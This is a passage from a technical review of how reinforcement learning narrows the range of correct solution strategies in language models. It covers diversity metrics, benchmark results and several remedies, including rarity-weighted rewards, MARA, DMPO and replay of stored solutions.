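When S and H are in the ratio 4:3, pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) is $1 - (0.571^2 + 0.429^2) = 0.49$. At 9:1 it falls to 0.18. The effective number of modes, $1/(1-\mathrm{PCMD})$, is 1.96 in the first case and 1.22 in the second. Unlike pass@k or a count of distinct solutions, PCMD does not rise merely because the policy is right more often.

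d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods in each of the five domains, using five random seeds. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In Python, the model could solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards. One caution is that PCMD requires at least two correct responses to a problem, and training changes which problems qualify. Part of the change may therefore come from averaging over a different set of problems.

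The researchers also tested seven frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each had fewer than 1.5 effective modes on problems with up to 355 different solutions. On the three easiest levels, the seven models answered 99.1% correctly, with an average PCMD of 0.23. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.57 but answered 27% correctly.

Sampling more responses recovered few additional solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered some problems 512 times each, and in Python it found between one and four solutions, less than 2% of those available. Combining responses from two different models covered more solutions than either model did alone, because different models settle on different solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues had no versions of these frontier models from before reinforcement learning, so they couldn't tell which stage of training had narrowed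 the range of solutions.

### Collapse in ordinary mathematics

Mathematical reasoning seems to narrow less. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models with six reinforcement learning methods on the same 8,000 problems. A language model grouped correct, valid solutions by their core strategy, and people audited the grouping. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, except for one method whose run broke down. "Modes kept" is the effective number of modes as a share of the number before training.

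| Training | MATH-500, one attempt (%) | MATH-500, pass@64 (%) | Modes kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| KL-Cov | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

Every method narrowed the range of solutions, but none by more than about a sixth at either model size. Training made only one pass through the problems, compared with eight in ModeBench, so longer training might narrow the range further.

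The methods that kept more modes also had higher pass@64. The two rankings are identical in this table, and their rank correlation was 0.81 with the 3-billion-parameter model. These correlations come from only five and six trained models, each with one seed, so they are suggestive at best. Accuracy on one attempt doesn't follow the same order, since DAPO kept slightly fewer modes than GRPO but was more than five points more accurate.

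### Rewarding rare solutions

Several remedies increase the reward for rare correct solutions. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort a group of rollouts by high-level strategy. It then divides each rollout's GRPO advantage by $f^\alpha$, where $f$ is the number of rollouts with the same strategy and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction.

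Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which acts earlier. It divides each reward by the share of the group with the same outcome before computing the advantages as usual. This cancels the extra reinforcement that a common outcome gets from appearing more often. With this change, the researchers' equations settle at equal probabilities for S and H when the rewards are equal.

The table shows each sample's advantage under both methods for the earlier GRPO group of four S, two H and two W. Here $\alpha = 1$, and S and H are treated as different outcomes.

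| Method | S | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Uniqueness-aware, W in its own cluster | +0.14 | +0.29 | −0.87 |
| Uniqueness-aware, W grouped with H | +0.14 | +0.14 | −0.43 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 0 | +1.41 | −1.41 |

The third row shows a weakness in the uniqueness-aware method, which includes wrong solutions in its clusters. W follows the same plan as H until its last step. If the judge groups W with H, H looks as common as S and gets no extra credit.

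Inverse probability scaling depends just as much on how an outcome is defined. If the outcome is the final answer, S and H both count as 45, and the advantages are the same as GRPO's. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their trained policy still collapses to a few paths within each outcome. To keep H from disappearing during training, a developer would need a program or a judge that can tell it from S.

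GX-Chen and colleagues avoid the need to identify modes. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks the correct response $z$ that the reference policy considers most likely, and gives every other correct response $y$ the reward

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Here $R(z)$ is the ordinary reward of $z$, and the bonus added to it exactly offsets the reference policy's preference. In the two-fork model with $\beta = 0.5$, H's reward would be 1.14 instead of 1, and the best policy would write S and H 48% of the time each. But for real text, MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual responses, not of modes. If S can be worded in a hundred ways and H in ten, the best policy still writes S ten times as often.

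### Matching a distribution and replaying solutions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. Training with the usual penalty minimizes reverse KL, the divergence from the policy to its target. Forward KL is the divergence from the target to the policy. If the target is 57% S and 43% H, a policy that drops H altogether has a reverse KL of only 0.56 but an infinite forward KL, because it gives zero probability to H, which the target includes. Their method, distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), builds a target distribution for each group of samples and approximately minimizes the forward KL to it.

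GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this diagnosis. They argue that if a model is flexible enough to match its target, both directions of KL lead to the same policy, so the problem is the target. They also prove that replacing the usual reverse KL penalty with a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to minimizing forward KL. Dymetman's example supports Li and colleagues when the model is too limited to match the target. Which view holds for language models therefore depends on how closely they can match the target, which none of these papers measures.

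None of the remedies so far can reinforce a solution that is missing from the current samples, as a rare one often is. d'Aliberti and colleagues solve this problem by storing one verified example of each mode the first time it appears. Training then adds a loss over the stored examples $\mathcal{B}$ for the problem:

$$L_{\mathrm{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{\log \pi(e_c \mid x)}{|e_c|}$$

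Here $e_c$ is the example of mode $c$ and $|e_c|$ is its length in tokens. A mode that appeared once counts as much as one that appeared a thousand times. If S had a probability of 0.95 and H 0.05, with equal lengths and a separate parameter for each, this loss would push H up and S down by equal amounts until they were equally likely. Adding the replay loss to MaxRL, a reinforcement learning method, gives Re:Max, and adding it to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, gives Re:Dr.

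### How the remedies compare

Each remedy has beaten ordinary training, but on a different test:

| Remedy | What the test measured | Ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness-aware rewards | Average pass@k up to k = 64 on AIME problems | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| MARA | Distinct kinds of answer to creative prompts | 3.96 | 4.14 to 4.62 |
| Inverse probability scaling | Share of valid causal explanations found | 16.0% | 43.9% |
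| Re:Max | Effective modes, harder Graph problems | 1.13 | 1.48 |

For DMPO, *Beyond Mode Collapse* reports improvements of 2.0% on mathematical reasoning and about 4% on optimization tasks.

Hu and colleagues have the most direct evidence for mathematics. Ordinary GRPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@k on AIME below its untrained level of 0.131, while the uniqueness-aware version raised it above that level. This advantage over the untrained model disappeared on mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, once k extended to 256.

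They also collected human solution methods for 20 AIME problems, usually three to five per problem, and checked which ones appeared in 32 samples. The trained model found more of these methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five human methods, while the untrained model found two. They did not compare it with a model trained by ordinary GRPO, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement.

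Inverse probability scaling has the largest gains, on HypoSpace, a benchmark that asks for hypotheses consistent with some data. In one task it found 90% of the valid three-dimensional structures, while GRPO found 32%. However, HypoSpace counts different answers rather than different reasoning paths to the same answer, and the method's results varied erratically with group size. MARA was tested on choosing between 1 and 2, on creative chat and on drug design, but not on mathematical reasoning. Its lower figure in the table is within the margin of error.

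Re:Max and Re:Dr have been compared most broadly. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, they scored higher than eight other training methods on both accuracy and diversity, averaged over ModeBench's five domains. Compared with Dr. GRPO, Re:Max had a 90% higher pass@8 and 1.9 times as many effective modes. The eight methods did not include uniqueness-aware rewards, MARA, inverse probability scaling or DMPO, so no common test covers all five remedies.

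To test whether equal weights mattered, d'Aliberti and colleagues also replayed modes in proportion to how often the policy had found them. Overall accuracy was about the same, but equal weights preserved more modes, including about 0.6 more per problem in Graph. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from replaying correct solutions, whatever their weights, and part of the gain in variety from weighting them equally. Replay takes an extra training update for each problem it revisits, and it can't preserve a solution that the policy never finds.

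A stronger KL penalty is a simpler alternative to replay, but averaged over three domains, it reduced accuracy more for the same diversity. In Python and PantryPlan, however, the KL penalty did better because the starting model's outputs were already varied enough.

### Pairs, lists and step scores

There is much less evidence on the other approaches. The main experiments on Step-DPO, TPO, GraphDPO and CU-DPO measured accuracy, not how many solution modes remained, so they did not test the claim that GraphDPO lets tied solutions coexist. The answer check in RLVR also treats S and H as tied, but RLVR still narrowed the policy, so removing a forced order between correct solutions is not enough to preserve them.

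The feedback loop could affect any method that samples new solutions from the policy during training, including GraphDPO and iterative DPO, because a path that appears more often also appears in more comparisons. A fixed dataset prevents this loop because the number of pairs containing S stays the same however common S becomes. But a fixed dataset of answer-checked pairs still doesn't determine the ratio of S to H.

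The two partial measurements for process rewards conflict. Pass@128 on the 2025 AIME was a few problems lower after SCOPE-RL's step grading. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, EP-GRPO kept the most modes of any method, 99.9% with the smaller model and 96.2% with the larger. EP-GRPO scores the reasoning process implicitly, using the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. It also weights advantages by the policy's uncertainty, so its result can't be credited to process guidance alone.

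### Is one reliable path enough?

Variety has the most practical value in search, where a system samples many solutions and a checker picks a correct one. Suppose one policy always uses the same method, which works on 60% of problems. More samples don't help, so its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 60%. A second policy splits its attempts equally between two methods that each work on 60% of problems, independently of each other. Its pass@1 is also 60%, but its pass@8 is about 84%.

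Variety can also make a model more robust when a task changes. d'Aliberti and colleagues took eight generated answers to a problem and withdrew an option, such as an ingredient or a colour. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left among the eight. During training, replay also increased the share of groups that contained both right and wrong answers, which are the only groups these methods learn from. In science, several hypotheses may fit the same data, and if a model always returns the same one, its users can't see how uncertain the conclusion is.

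However, someone who asks how many handshakes take place needs the answer, 45, and a second derivation adds little. The benefit in search also disappears without a way to identify which of the eight samples is right. On ModeBench, the frontier models were nearly always correct despite their narrow range, while the most varied small model was usually wrong. d'Aliberti and colleagues caution that additional modes are not inherently better, since a solution can pass the check and still be risky or costly.

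One reliable path is enough only if training settles on a good one. The feedback loop reinforces whichever correct path was more likely at the start, and an answer check can't distinguish between paths that all succeed. If the training problems involve ten people, a policy could settle on adding the terms one by one and stop using the multiply-and-halve method, which it would need for 5,000 people. Including large numbers in the training problems would prevent that particular loss, because the long sum would start to fail.
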